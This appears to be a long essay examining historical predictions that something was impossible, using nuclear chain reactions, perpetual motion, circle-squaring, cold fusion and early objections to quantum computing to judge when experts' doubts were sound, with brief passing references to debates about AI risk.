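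Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons were especially good at transforming nuclei. In his January 1936 lecture, Rutherford said this opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" of producing these neutrons in quantity for little energy. He had identified the right condition, but he died in 1937, before anyone met it.

*Advent calendar #23* describes the historian John Jenkin's suggestion that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect. There is some evidence for this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But he was more probably unsure, since someone trying to hide the route to a weapon would hardly have pointed to slow neutrons in a public lecture.

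### An argument from the age of the Earth

Rutherford gave another argument privately to the chemist Arthur Smithells. He wrote that Smithells need not worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

The Earth's survival is a good argument against the fear Rutherford joked about in 1903, that some detonator might start a wave of disintegration through all matter and turn the globe to helium. Lightning, meteorites and volcanoes have had billions of years to set off such a wave in ordinary rock and water. But the Earth's survival does not rule out a reaction that needs materials in an arrangement nature does not produce. Assuming that it does is similar to LeConte's earlier mistake of taking the heaviest bird as the limit for flying machines.

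Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who first explained nuclear fission, reasoned the same way in early 1939. He concluded that splitting uranium could not release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, because otherwise uranium deposits would already have exploded. Ore does not explode today because about 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits easily when a slow neutron hits it. Engineers can make a chain reaction possible by separating the two, or by placing lumps of uranium among blocks of very pure graphite, which slow the neutrons down.

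A natural reactor also once ran at Oklo in Gabon. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, with a half-life of 0.70 billion years against 4.47 billion, so two billion years ago it made up about 3.7% of natural uranium, a share similar to that in the fuel of many modern power stations. In rich ore from roughly that period, groundwater slowed the neutrons and allowed a chain reaction. Rutherford could not have known this, but Oklo gives his test a positive result. It also supports the reassurance he gave Smithells, since the reaction did the planet no noticeable harm.

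The age-of-the-Earth argument still has defenders. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, replies in a footnote that engineers can arrange atoms to split on purpose, so the Earth's survival is not strong evidence against reactors. This reply is correct, and would be even if there had been no natural reactor at Oklo.

### Millikan, Einstein and Bohr

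Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, wanted to calm public fears that scientists might blow up the world. He argued that measurements of atomic masses showed that only the heavy elements, essentially the radioactive ones, would release energy by disintegrating. These made up less than 1% of matter, and most other elements were already in their most stable state. He concluded that people were "powerless to do any titanic physical damage".

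Badash and colleagues object that Millikan ignored the energy available from joining light nuclei, and that 1% of the Earth's crust is a great deal of material. The true share of uranium is far smaller than 1%, but the objection still holds. Millikan had shown that most of the Earth could not serve as nuclear fuel, which does not limit the energy available from the rest. A cubic kilometre of granite weighs about 2.7 billion tonnes, and at three parts per million it contains some 8,000 tonnes of uranium. Splitting every nucleus in one kilogram of that uranium would release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

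Albert Einstein's view reached the public in December 1934 under the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". The headline called efforts to release the energy fruitless but gave no reasons, so it is little help in judging his argument.

Niels Bohr, who understood the nucleus better than almost anyone, did give reasons. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy that impacts much more violent than experimenters could yet produce might make a nucleus throw out several particles, or even explode. He did not think this would lead to usable energy, and said that the more knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He was considering high-energy impacts, but a uranium-235 nucleus is so close to breaking that a slow neutron is enough to split it, and nearly all the energy released comes from the nucleus itself.

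The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave the best answer of the period. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". Landau had the same facts as the others, but he recognized that they did not settle whether such a reaction existed.

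### The believers

Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, was sure that people would one day release the atom's energy. During the First World War he wrote that radioactive elements give out nearly a million times as much energy as a similar weight of matter had ever yielded. One pound would match the energy of 150 tons of dynamite. He admitted that nobody knew how to release this energy at will, and he had already noted in his early lectures that, unlike in a chemical explosive, one disintegrating atom does not set off the next.

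The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky went further in 1922, writing that people would soon control atomic energy. He thought this would happen perhaps in the near future or perhaps after a century, but "it is clear that it will inevitably happen". He urged scientists to accept responsibility for the consequences. The first nuclear reactor ran twenty years later, within the range he gave.

Both men were right, but they knew only how much energy was in the atom, not how to get it out fast enough. Some forecasts that also considered only the amount of energy were poor. After Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radium keeps itself warm, the press claimed that an ounce could drive a 50-horsepower car round the world at 30 miles an hour. An ounce contains enough energy for the trip, but it gives off only about 4 watts, and the car needs about 37,000. Even with a perfect engine,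 the radium would take around a thousand years to supply the energy.

Vernadsky's "inevitably" also depended on facts he could not have known. If the half-life of uranium-235 were 70 million years instead of 700 million, practically none would be left on Earth, and the first reactor could not have been built the way it was. He deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously and for giving a wide range of dates, but he was more certain than his evidence justified.

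### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London after fleeing Germany, read the newspaper reports of Rutherford's speech. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls that he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of an element that would absorb one neutron and emit two. A large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. If every neutron split a nucleus, each generation would split twice as many nuclei as the last, and the eightieth would split about 1.2 × 10²⁴, or nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

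Badash and colleagues give a less tidy account, in which Szilard visited Rutherford and proposed a chain reaction of charged particles. Helium nuclei would knock out protons, and the protons would split lithium. Rutherford was right to reject this proposal, because each step had a tiny chance of success and a chain of them was hopeless. By Szilard's own account, Rutherford threw him out of the office. Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned Szilard's thoughts from charged particles to neutrons.

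Szilard began applying for patents in the spring of 1934, and he had the one on chain reactions assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The general idea was sound, and Szilard believed it was the first development of the concept of critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. But he was wrong about the details. His main candidate was beryllium, because the published masses implied that its nucleus could split into two helium nuclei and a neutron and release energy. The published mass of helium was wrong. Splitting beryllium this way takes about 1.6 MeV, but an error of one part in 4,000 in helium's mass is enough to make the reaction appear to release energy.

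The final patent also relied on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist. In an early draft, Szilard described uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up, because they were radioactive, but he removed the passage. The final version named no element that would work. A physicist who read it in 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it.

Refusing to look for a suitable element is harder to defend. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements and thought £2,000 would pay for it, but he could not raise the money. His survey might have missed fission, as Fermi's group did in 1934 when it fired neutrons at uranium and split some of it without realising. But £2,000 was a small sum for a search that could have settled the question.

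By the end of 1938 even Szilard had given up. His last promising candidate, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 MeV. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal by cable on 26 January.

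Physicists could have calculated that energy years earlier, because they knew the masses well enough, but they had not thought of a heavy nucleus splitting in half. When the news reached Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a supposed proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later his colleague Luis Alvarez showed him the pulses on an oscilloscope, and within minutes Oppenheimer was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons.

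### Fermi's ten per cent

Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons fission released. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the matter secret from Germany, and his friend Isidor Rabi passed this on to Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University. By Szilard's later account, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

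If Anyone Builds It uses this exchange to show that an expert's first intuition can be a bad guide to drastic change. Fermi was speaking in early 1939, after the discovery of fission, but the book moves straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's reply, as if Fermi had dismissed the idea when it was new. The later date makes his estimate of 10 per cent, which would have been generous in 1933, harder to excuse.

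There was already a reason to expect fission to release neutrons. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 144 neutrons. It can split into barium and krypton, whose heaviest stable forms hold 82 and 50 neutrons, or 132 in total. The fragments therefore start with at least 12 neutrons too many to be stable. Radioactive decay can turn some of the surplus into protons, but it would be surprising if no neutrons escaped.

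A chain reaction also required that enough neutrons escape, and that enough of those reach other uranium nuclei before something else absorbed them. If the three conditions had chances of 80%, 50% and 40%, the chance of meeting all of them would be 16%, which is not far from Fermi's figure. Later work showed that the obstacles were real. Experiments in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 found between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission (the correct average is about 2.5), yet Fermi and Szilard could not get a chain reaction from natural uranium in ordinary water, which absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to graphite, and had to find purer graphite and uranium than anyone had needed before.

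A bomb was a separate problem, and Fermi remained sceptical about it. Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. This was a different object from the ore that had reassured him a year earlier. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated the smallest sphere that would explode:

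1. They guessed that each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres to a neutron. This figure is the fission cross-section.
2. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the metal has about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre, so a neutron travels on average 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³), or 2.6 centimetres, before it splits one.
3. Peierls's theory put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
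4. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so their answer was nearly 80 times too small. Pearson's *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) traces the error to the guessed cross-section. The mass in their formula depends on the cube of the distance a neutron travels, so a cross-section four times too large makes the mass 64 times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still judges the analysis fundamentally sound.

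The conclusion survived the error because it had a wide margin. An aircraft can carry a bomb containing 46 kilograms of uranium-235, and about 6.4 tonnes of natural uranium contain that much. Underestimating the mass was also lucky, because the correct figure would have made the separation plant look nearly 80 times as large, and officials might have left the project until after the war. Instead, Mark Oliphant took the memorandum to American physicists, and the joint project to build a bomb began late in 1941, as *Fermi and Szilard* recounts.

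On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team at the University of Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard says he shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down as a black day in the history of mankind.

Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was probably too low, given the surplus of neutrons, but one outcome can't show that it was badly calibrated, since events rated at 10 per cent should happen one time in ten. His clearer mistake was to dismiss the matter because the chance was only 10 per cent. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. A 10 per cent chance of a new kind of bomb easily justified the $2,000 that Szilard borrowed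 to rent a gram of radium. He and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons in one afternoon in March 1939.

Fermi also acted on his own estimate of the odds. He ran a separate neutron experiment that spring and went to Washington to brief the US Navy, which took no action.

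## Perpetual motion and cold fusion, where the sceptics were right

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining perpetual motion machines, along with solutions to three old geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. It could not prove that any of the four was impossible, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. Nobody has managed any of the four since, but anthologies of blunders leave out correct dismissals like this one.

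### The ban of 1775

Squaring the circle means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. For a circle of radius 1, the square's sides must be √π long. In 1775 Monsieur de la Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, sent the Academy a memoir claiming that π was 256/81, or about 3.1605. He had defined the square root of a quantity as an eighth of it. Archimedes had shown about two thousand years earlier that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, so the valet's value was wrong from the second decimal place.

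The Academy had received more than 300 memoirs on the subject since 1686, according to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*. On 3 May its members voted to accept no more. The minutes name only circle squaring, but the ban also covered the other problems. The Academy published four reasons for its decision on the circle:

1. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown that no general method gives the area of every sector of a circle from its chord, and the same presumably held for the whole circle.
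2. More than 70 years of experience had shown that correcting circle squarers was useless, because nothing would dissuade them.
3. People believed that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and a public declaration was the best way to disabuse them.
4. The obsession had ruined several families, so humanity required the Academy to discourage it.

Only the appeal to Gregory and Newton bears on whether anyone could square the circle, and it does not rule it out, because a problem with no general solution can still have solutions in special cases. No procedure with compass and straightedge trisects every angle, for example, but a right angle can be trisected by constructing an angle of 30 degrees. The whole circle might have been a special case too. Johann Heinrich Lambert had recently proved that π is irrational, but that did not settle the matter either, since some irrational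 lengths can be constructed, such as √2, the diagonal of a square with sides of 1.

Jacob doubts the claim about ruined families. She identified about 150 circle squarers who wrote to the Academy, and only ten or so behaved unreasonably. One was Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, who promised nearly 3,000 gold louis to anyone who could refute him. A member of the Academy did so in 1727, and a court had to make Mathulon pay. But people did believe there was a reward, and they went on believing it after the ban. In 1852 Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* reported that many Americans still thought the French Academy and the Royal Society offered great prizes for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion.

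The Academy distinguished strong suspicion from proof. Its memoirs for 1701 remark that geometers would long ago have agreed unanimously that squaring the circle was impossible if they had dared to judge on likelihood alone. By 1775 the Academy had little more proof, but it had many more claimed solutions to read. Deciding whether to keep reading them required much less evidence than proving a theorem. After 300 failures in a row, even someone with no opinion about geometry should have given the next one well under a 1% chance of being right.

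### The proofs

Each step with a compass and straightedge finds where lines and circles meet, which amounts to solving an equation of the first or second degree. Starting from a length of 1, a geometer can therefore reach only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Any such length is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Once all possible factors have been taken out, the degree of that equation must be 1, 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two. Wantzel used this fact in 1837 to settle two of the problems:

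- Doubling the cube means constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one. It needs a length of ∛2, which solves *x*³ − 2 = 0. The degree is 3.
- Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees needs the cosine of 20 degrees, which solves 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0. The degree is again 3.

The proof for the circle came later, in 1882, 107 years after the ban. Ferdinand Lindemann showed that π does not solve any equation of this kind, whatever its degree, so nobody can construct √π.

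The Academy could not have been sure of this from the long record of failure. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss, aged 18, found that the same tools can construct a regular polygon with 17 sides, although nobody had added a new kind of polygon to the Greeks' list in about two thousand years. The cosine he needed solves an equation of degree 8, a power of two. If the Academy had also banned new polygons in 1775 because nobody had found one, Gauss would have proved it wrong 21 years later. Far more people had tried to square the circle, so their failure was better evidence that it was impossible, but not proof.

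### Why no wheel turns itself

The first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which appeared a few years before the ban, argued in its article *Perpetual Movement* that perpetual motion is impossible because, when bodies act on one another, any gain of motion in one direction comes with an equal gain in the opposite direction. The premise is true, but it doesn't rule out a gain in energy. The fragments of an exploding bomb also fly apart with equal and opposite motion, and they have a great deal of energy that they lacked before. About a century earlier, Christiaan Huygens had stated a more useful principle, that weights moving under gravity alone cannot raise their common centre of gravity.

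This principle explains why one of the oldest recorded designs fails. Verance and Dircks (1916), in *Perpetual Motion*, describe a wheel drawn by a thirteenth-century architect, Villard de Honnecourt, with seven heavy mallets hinged to its rim. The mallets were supposed to swing outwards on the way down, giving them more leverage, and lie closer in on the way up. But after a seventh of a turn, each mallet has taken the place of the one ahead of it, so the weights are at the same total height as before. Gravity has therefore supplied no net energy, and friction has used some up. The same argument works for any number of weights and any shape of arm.

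Verance and Dircks sort the failed machines by the principle their inventors relied on. Besides weights, inventors tried water, siphons, magnets and capillary attraction, and by 1916 liquid air and radium. People in different countries and centuries came up with practically the same devices. The book also points out that most inventors presumably tested their machines at home and kept quiet when they failed. The known failures must therefore be a small share of the total, though a success would have been much harder to keep quiet.

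In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz extended the argument about weights to heat, electricity and magnetism. *From the Heat phenomena*, a physics text, notes that the Academy made its decision long before this. Helmholtz took the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point for his account of energy, so the failed machines were part of the evidence for the law of conservation of energy, which now rules them out. That law did not rule out an engine that turns all the heat it takes in into work, such as a ship's engine drawing heat from the sea. The second law of thermodynamics ruled this out in the 1850s, and The Skeptic's *Perpetuum mobile* classifies proposals by which of the two laws they would break.

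The verdict of 1775 is therefore a counterexample to the view that correct claims of impossibility rested on quantitative arguments. It held because inventors had failed with very different designs and because, for machines driven by weights, a single principle explained every failure. Newcomb, who cited the geometers' failure to trisect the angle as a precedent for the aeroplane, had no such principle. Flying machines failed because of problems such as heavy engines or weak wings, and builders could work on each of these. Their results also improved over the years, while no self-turning wheel came closer to working than Villard's. Birds were evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible, whereas nothing in nature runs without a source of energy.

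Verance and Dircks report that inventors were unmoved by all this, because experts had also called the telephone and the aeroplane impossible. (Yampolskiy compares the search for AI safety to perpetual motion.)

### Fusion in a jar

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, in place of ordinary hydrogen. A palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium. They said their cells gave off more heat than any chemical process could explain.

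The claim was astonishing because deuterium nuclei repel each other. They have to come within about 10⁻⁵ nanometres to fuse, and in ordinary matter they are thousands of times further apart. Quantum mechanics allows them to tunnel through the barrier now and then. In a preprint dated 7 April, Koonin and Nauenberg (1989), in *Cold Fusion in Isotopic Hydrogen Molecules*, calculated how often this happens in a molecule of deuterium gas:

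1. They solved the equation of quantum mechanics for the two nuclei to find the probability density at the distance where fusion can occur. It works out at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ per cubic centimetre.
2. They multiplied this by a constant for how readily deuterium nuclei fuse once they meet, which is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ cubic centimetres per second.
3. The result is 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ fusions per second in each molecule.

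To see how far short this falls, take one watt of heat, the largest order of magnitude that anyone reported. It requires about 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second. A cubic centimetre of palladium, with one deuterium atom for every atom of metal, holds about 3.4 × 10²² pairs of deuterium nuclei, so

rate needed = 1.7 × 10¹² ÷ 3.4 × 10²² = 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per pair per second

That is more than 10⁵³ times the calculated rate. Koonin and Nauenberg's own table implies a gap of about 54 orders of magnitude, because they assumed the Utah claim required a rate near 10⁻⁹. In the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a panel set up by the US government to review the claims wrote that the rate in deuterium gas comes to one fusion a year in a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's.

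Calculations of tunnelling are extremely sensitive to their inputs. Koonin and Nauenberg found that an earlier estimate of the fusion rate was too low by ten orders of magnitude because it treated the electrons too crudely. Even if their new figure were wrong by as much, it would still be more than 40 orders of magnitude below the rate claimed for cold fusion. The sceptics' conclusion could therefore withstand an error that would be fatal in most of physics.

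### A real way round the barrier

Koonin and Nauenberg acknowledged that their calculation was for free molecules, whereas deuterium in palladium splits into separate atoms. Applying the result to palladium assumed that the metal did not bring the nuclei closer together. To measure how strong the metal's effect would have to be, they supposed that the electrons binding the nuclei were heavier than real ones. Heavier electrons would hold the nuclei closer together, which would increase the fusion rate very steeply.

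| Mass of the binding particle (electron = 1) | Fusions per second in each molecule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 207 (a muon, with deuterium and tritium) | about 10¹² |

The process in the last row is real. A muon is a particle with the same charge as an electron and 207 times the mass. When a muon replaces an electron in a hydrogen molecule, the nuclei sit so close together that they fuse almost at once, even in the cold. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley observed this in 1956. Someone who had argued from the repulsion between nuclei that fusion could never occur at room temperature would have been wrong, even if their calculations for ordinary molecules were correct.

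Muons fail to give useful power for a different reason. A muon survives for about two millionths of a second and can start one fusion after another, but eventually it sticks to a helium nucleus it helped make. Experimenters have obtained around 150 fusions per muon in mixtures of deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. At 17.6 MeV each, these fusions release about 2,600 MeV, while an accelerator uses at least 5,000 MeV to make the muon. Rutherford described the same kind of energy shortfall for protons on lithium, although muons come far closer to breaking even.

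Since one loophole was real, it was reasonable to look for others that might explain the Utah claim, and the Energy Research Advisory Board went through the candidates. The closest deuterium nuclei in palladium are about 0.17 nanometres apart, compared with 0.074 in the gas, so the metal does not squeeze them together. Some metals have electrons that behave as if they were very heavy, but this effect is spread over many atoms and does nothing at the short distances where tunnelling takes place. Koonin and Nauenberg had suggested that any fusion was more likely to be between deuterium and ordinary hydrogen, which is about 3 × 10⁸ times faster than fusion between two deuterium nuclei and releases no neutrons. That reaction releases gamma rays of a known energy, but several groups looked for them and found none.

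### The missing neutrons

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either a neutron and a light form of helium or a proton and tritium, about equally often. One watt of fusion would release nearly 10¹² neutrons a second, enough to kill an unshielded person standing a metre away within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion would have produced along with the heat they claimed, and even those turned out to be an artefact. A group at MIT pointed out that the peak in their published data was narrower than their type of detector could produce. Other physicists then monitored cells in Pons's own laboratory for 67 hours and saw no neutrons above the background.

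Defenders suggested that fusion inside a metal might produce only tritium and protons. But the tritium would hit nearby deuterium and make about 10⁸ neutrons a second for every watt, which would also be easy to detect. Others proposed that the nuclei formed ordinary helium and passed the energy straight to the metal. That reaction is normally about ten million times rarer than the other two, and it should have left helium behind. Several laboratories had examined electrodes by the time of the report, and none had reported finding helium.

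The evidence on heat was more mixed than people now remember. The panel listed 13 groups with papers reporting no excess heat and five, including the Utah group, with papers reporting some. Counting unpublished reports, 26 groups had found none and 16 had found some. Physics Today reported in December 1989 that attempts had failed at MIT, Caltech and hundreds of other places. Sandia had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a summary of work at US national laboratories that the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) received in June.

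How the positive results arose matters more than how many groups reported them. Some of the electricity in a cell splits heavy water, and that energy leaves with the gas. Experimenters with open cells accounted for this by subtracting 1.527 volts times the current from the input power, or about 1.5 watts at one ampere. If some of the gas recombined inside the cell, its energy came back as heat and looked like an excess. Most of the claimed excesses were smaller than this correction, and most groups who used closed cells and recombined all the gas found no excess heat. When groups that reported heat sent their cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect usually did not appear. The panel's members visited several laboratories and never saw a cell that was supposedly producing excess heat at the time.

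The panel still did not say that every claim had been disproved. It could not explain some reported bursts of heat, and it noted that believers could dismiss any negative experiment as one that had failed for unknown reasons. It advised against a special programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. This policy was more cautious than the Paris Academy's, and it was justified because such experiments would cost little compared with the value of a new energy source, if one were found.

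### Later experiments

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*, four American and Canadian scientists separately reviewed the Utah experiments and found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it. Reviewers for the US Department of Energy reached much the same conclusions in 2004 as the department's first review had in 1989. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) compares the two. In 2015 Google convened and funded a group from several institutions to look again, and the group published its results in *Nature* in 2019. It found no evidence for the cold fusion claims but identified several questions worth pursuing, according to GPS Daily's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*.

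One member, Curtis Berlinguette, pursued them at the University of British Columbia. The university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes his team's bench-top machine, the Thunderbird Reactor. It fires deuterium ions at one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell feeds more deuterium into the metal. One volt packs in as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure would, and the university reports an average increase of 15% in the fusion rate.

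This does not revive the claim of 1989. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) explains that the accelerator gets nuclei through the barrier by giving the ions high energy. The electrochemistry only gives the ions more deuterium to hit. Nature Asia (2025) puts the output at about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, so the machine would need to be 15 billion times more efficient to break even. That output is still some 1,700 fusions a second, which physicists can detect by counting neutrons. The Utah cells supposedly produced up to a billion times as much power, but without the corresponding neutrons.

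*When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (Marlin, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Berkeley Lab measured a much larger effect, with fusion rates in palladium and titanium foils up to 10¹⁸ times those of bare nuclei at energies below 2.5 keV. Berkeley Lab (2026) is also offering to license a related method, in which alpha particles from a radioactive source strike deuterium held in a metal and trigger fusion. The metal stays at ambient temperature, but the alpha particles supply the energy, and the reactions give off the usual protons and neutrons.

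The factor of 10¹⁸ is too small to supply the missing 53 orders of magnitude. Multiplying Koonin and Nauenberg's rate by it gives only 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ fusions per second, and one watt from a cubic centimetre of palladium would need a rate about 10³⁵ times higher. Even this calculation is generous, because the factor compares nuclei in a metal with bare nuclei, which have no electrons around them to weaken their repulsion. Koonin and Nauenberg's molecules already had electrons, so applying the full factor partly counts the electrons twice.

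## Quantum computers and the objection from noise

In the mid-1990s several physicists calculated that a large quantum computer would lose its information long before it finished a useful task. Like the critics of cold fusion, they relied on sound physics and numerical estimates, so Deutsch was wrong to count quantum computers among the inventions that people doubted only from intuition. But their calculations were for machines that do not correct their own errors. By late 2026 experimenters had made small error-corrected memories that outperformed the individual components they were built from, though nobody had built a machine large enough for the tasks that made quantum computing famous.

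### How noise destroys a quantum computation

A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written

*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩

The numbers *a* and *b* are the qubit's amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² or 1 with probability |*b*|², and destroys the combination. A thousand qubits have an amplitude for every string of a thousand 0s and 1s, which makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ amplitudes. A quantum algorithm changes them so that the amplitudes for wrong answers cancel and those for right answers add up. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs found such an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly, and so break much of the encryption then in use.

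The cancelling works only if the amplitudes keep their exact relation to one another. If a stray photon or a fluctuating field interacts with a qubit in a way that depends on whether the qubit is 0 or 1, the effect is the same as measuring the qubit. Physicists call this decoherence.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, was the leading advocate of caution about quantum computing. He urged theorists to work out how imperfect parts and contact with the outside world would affect a real machine, and he saw quantum computing as partly a return to analogue computing. When a voltage in a digital computer drifts, the circuit restores it to the level for 0 or 1. A quantum amplitude can take any value in a continuous range, so it has no standard level to return to, and small errors add up.

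In 1995 Unruh, in *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*, did part of this work for the simplest case, a memory of *L* qubits that only has to hold its contents. If each qubit keeps a fraction *J* of its coherence, then

probability that the memory survives = ((1 + *J*) ÷ 2)^*L*

With *J* at 0.99, a memory of 1,000 qubits survives about one time in 150, and one of 2,000 qubits about one time in 23,000. Repeating the program until it works does not help, because the number of runs grows exponentially with *L* and eliminates the quantum computer's advantage. Unruh also found that decoherence gets much worse once a computation outlasts a certain time, which is shorter at higher temperatures. He estimated that to factor a 1,000-bit number within that time at one degree above absolute zero, the machine would have to run at the frequency of light. He called this a weak limit and did not say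 that quantum computers were impossible.

Haroche and Raimond, in *Quantum Computing*, a 1996 article with the subtitle "Dream or Nightmare?", were blunter. They compared the time *T* for which a qubit keeps its state with the time *t* that one operation takes. The ratio *T*/*t* has to be about as large as the number of qubits times the number of operations:

- Factoring a 4-bit number takes about 20 qubits and 20,000 operations, so the ratio must be about 400,000.
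- The requirement grows at least as the cube of the number's length. For 400 bits it is 100³ × 400,000, or 4 × 10¹¹.
- The best ion-trap gate of the time took a tenth of a millisecond, so each qubit would have to keep its state for 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 15 months.

Faster gates would not close the gap, because they need a stronger laser, which makes the ion more likely to jump to an unstable state and lose its information. Haroche and Raimond put the highest possible ratio for gates of this type at about 3 × 10⁶, roughly 100,000 times too low. They concluded that large calculations would remain "an impossible dream for the foreseeable future". Their arithmetic was right, and they stated that it assumed no error correction.

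### Correcting errors without copying

Computers ordinarily protect data from noise by keeping copies. A computer can store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and if one bit flips, it can recover the original value from the other two. Quantum computers seemed unable to do this because of the no-cloning theorem. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

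The proof is short. Suppose a device copies 0 and 1 correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the device acts on each part of a combination separately and turns *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ into

*a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩

Two real copies would be

(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩) = *a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩

These match only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the device can copy only ordinary bits. Checking for errors looked equally hopeless, since measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

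The theorem is sound, but, like the theorems about computation that some writers use against AI control, it needs a bridging premise. Here the premise is that correcting errors requires copies. In 1995 Shor showed that it does not, with a code built on the very kind of state that the failed copier produces. To correct a flipped bit:

1. Spread the qubit over three, as *a*|000⟩ + *b*|111⟩. The three are now entangled, which means that they share a state that none of them has alone. None is a copy of the original.
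2. Suppose that noise flips the second qubit. The state becomes *a*|010⟩ + *b*|101⟩.
3. Measure whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree, without measuring any single qubit. The answer to both is no in either half of the state, so the measurement reveals nothing about *a* and *b* and leaves them intact.
4. Two disagreements mean that the second qubit flipped, so flip it back.

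Noise can also change the sign between the two halves, giving *a*|000⟩ − *b*|111⟩, and these comparisons would miss that. Shor therefore used three blocks of three qubits. Leaving out a constant factor, he encoded

|0⟩ as (|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)

|1⟩ as (|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)

Comparing qubits within a block finds a flipped bit, and comparing the signs of the blocks finds a flipped sign. Together they correct any error on any one of the nine qubits.

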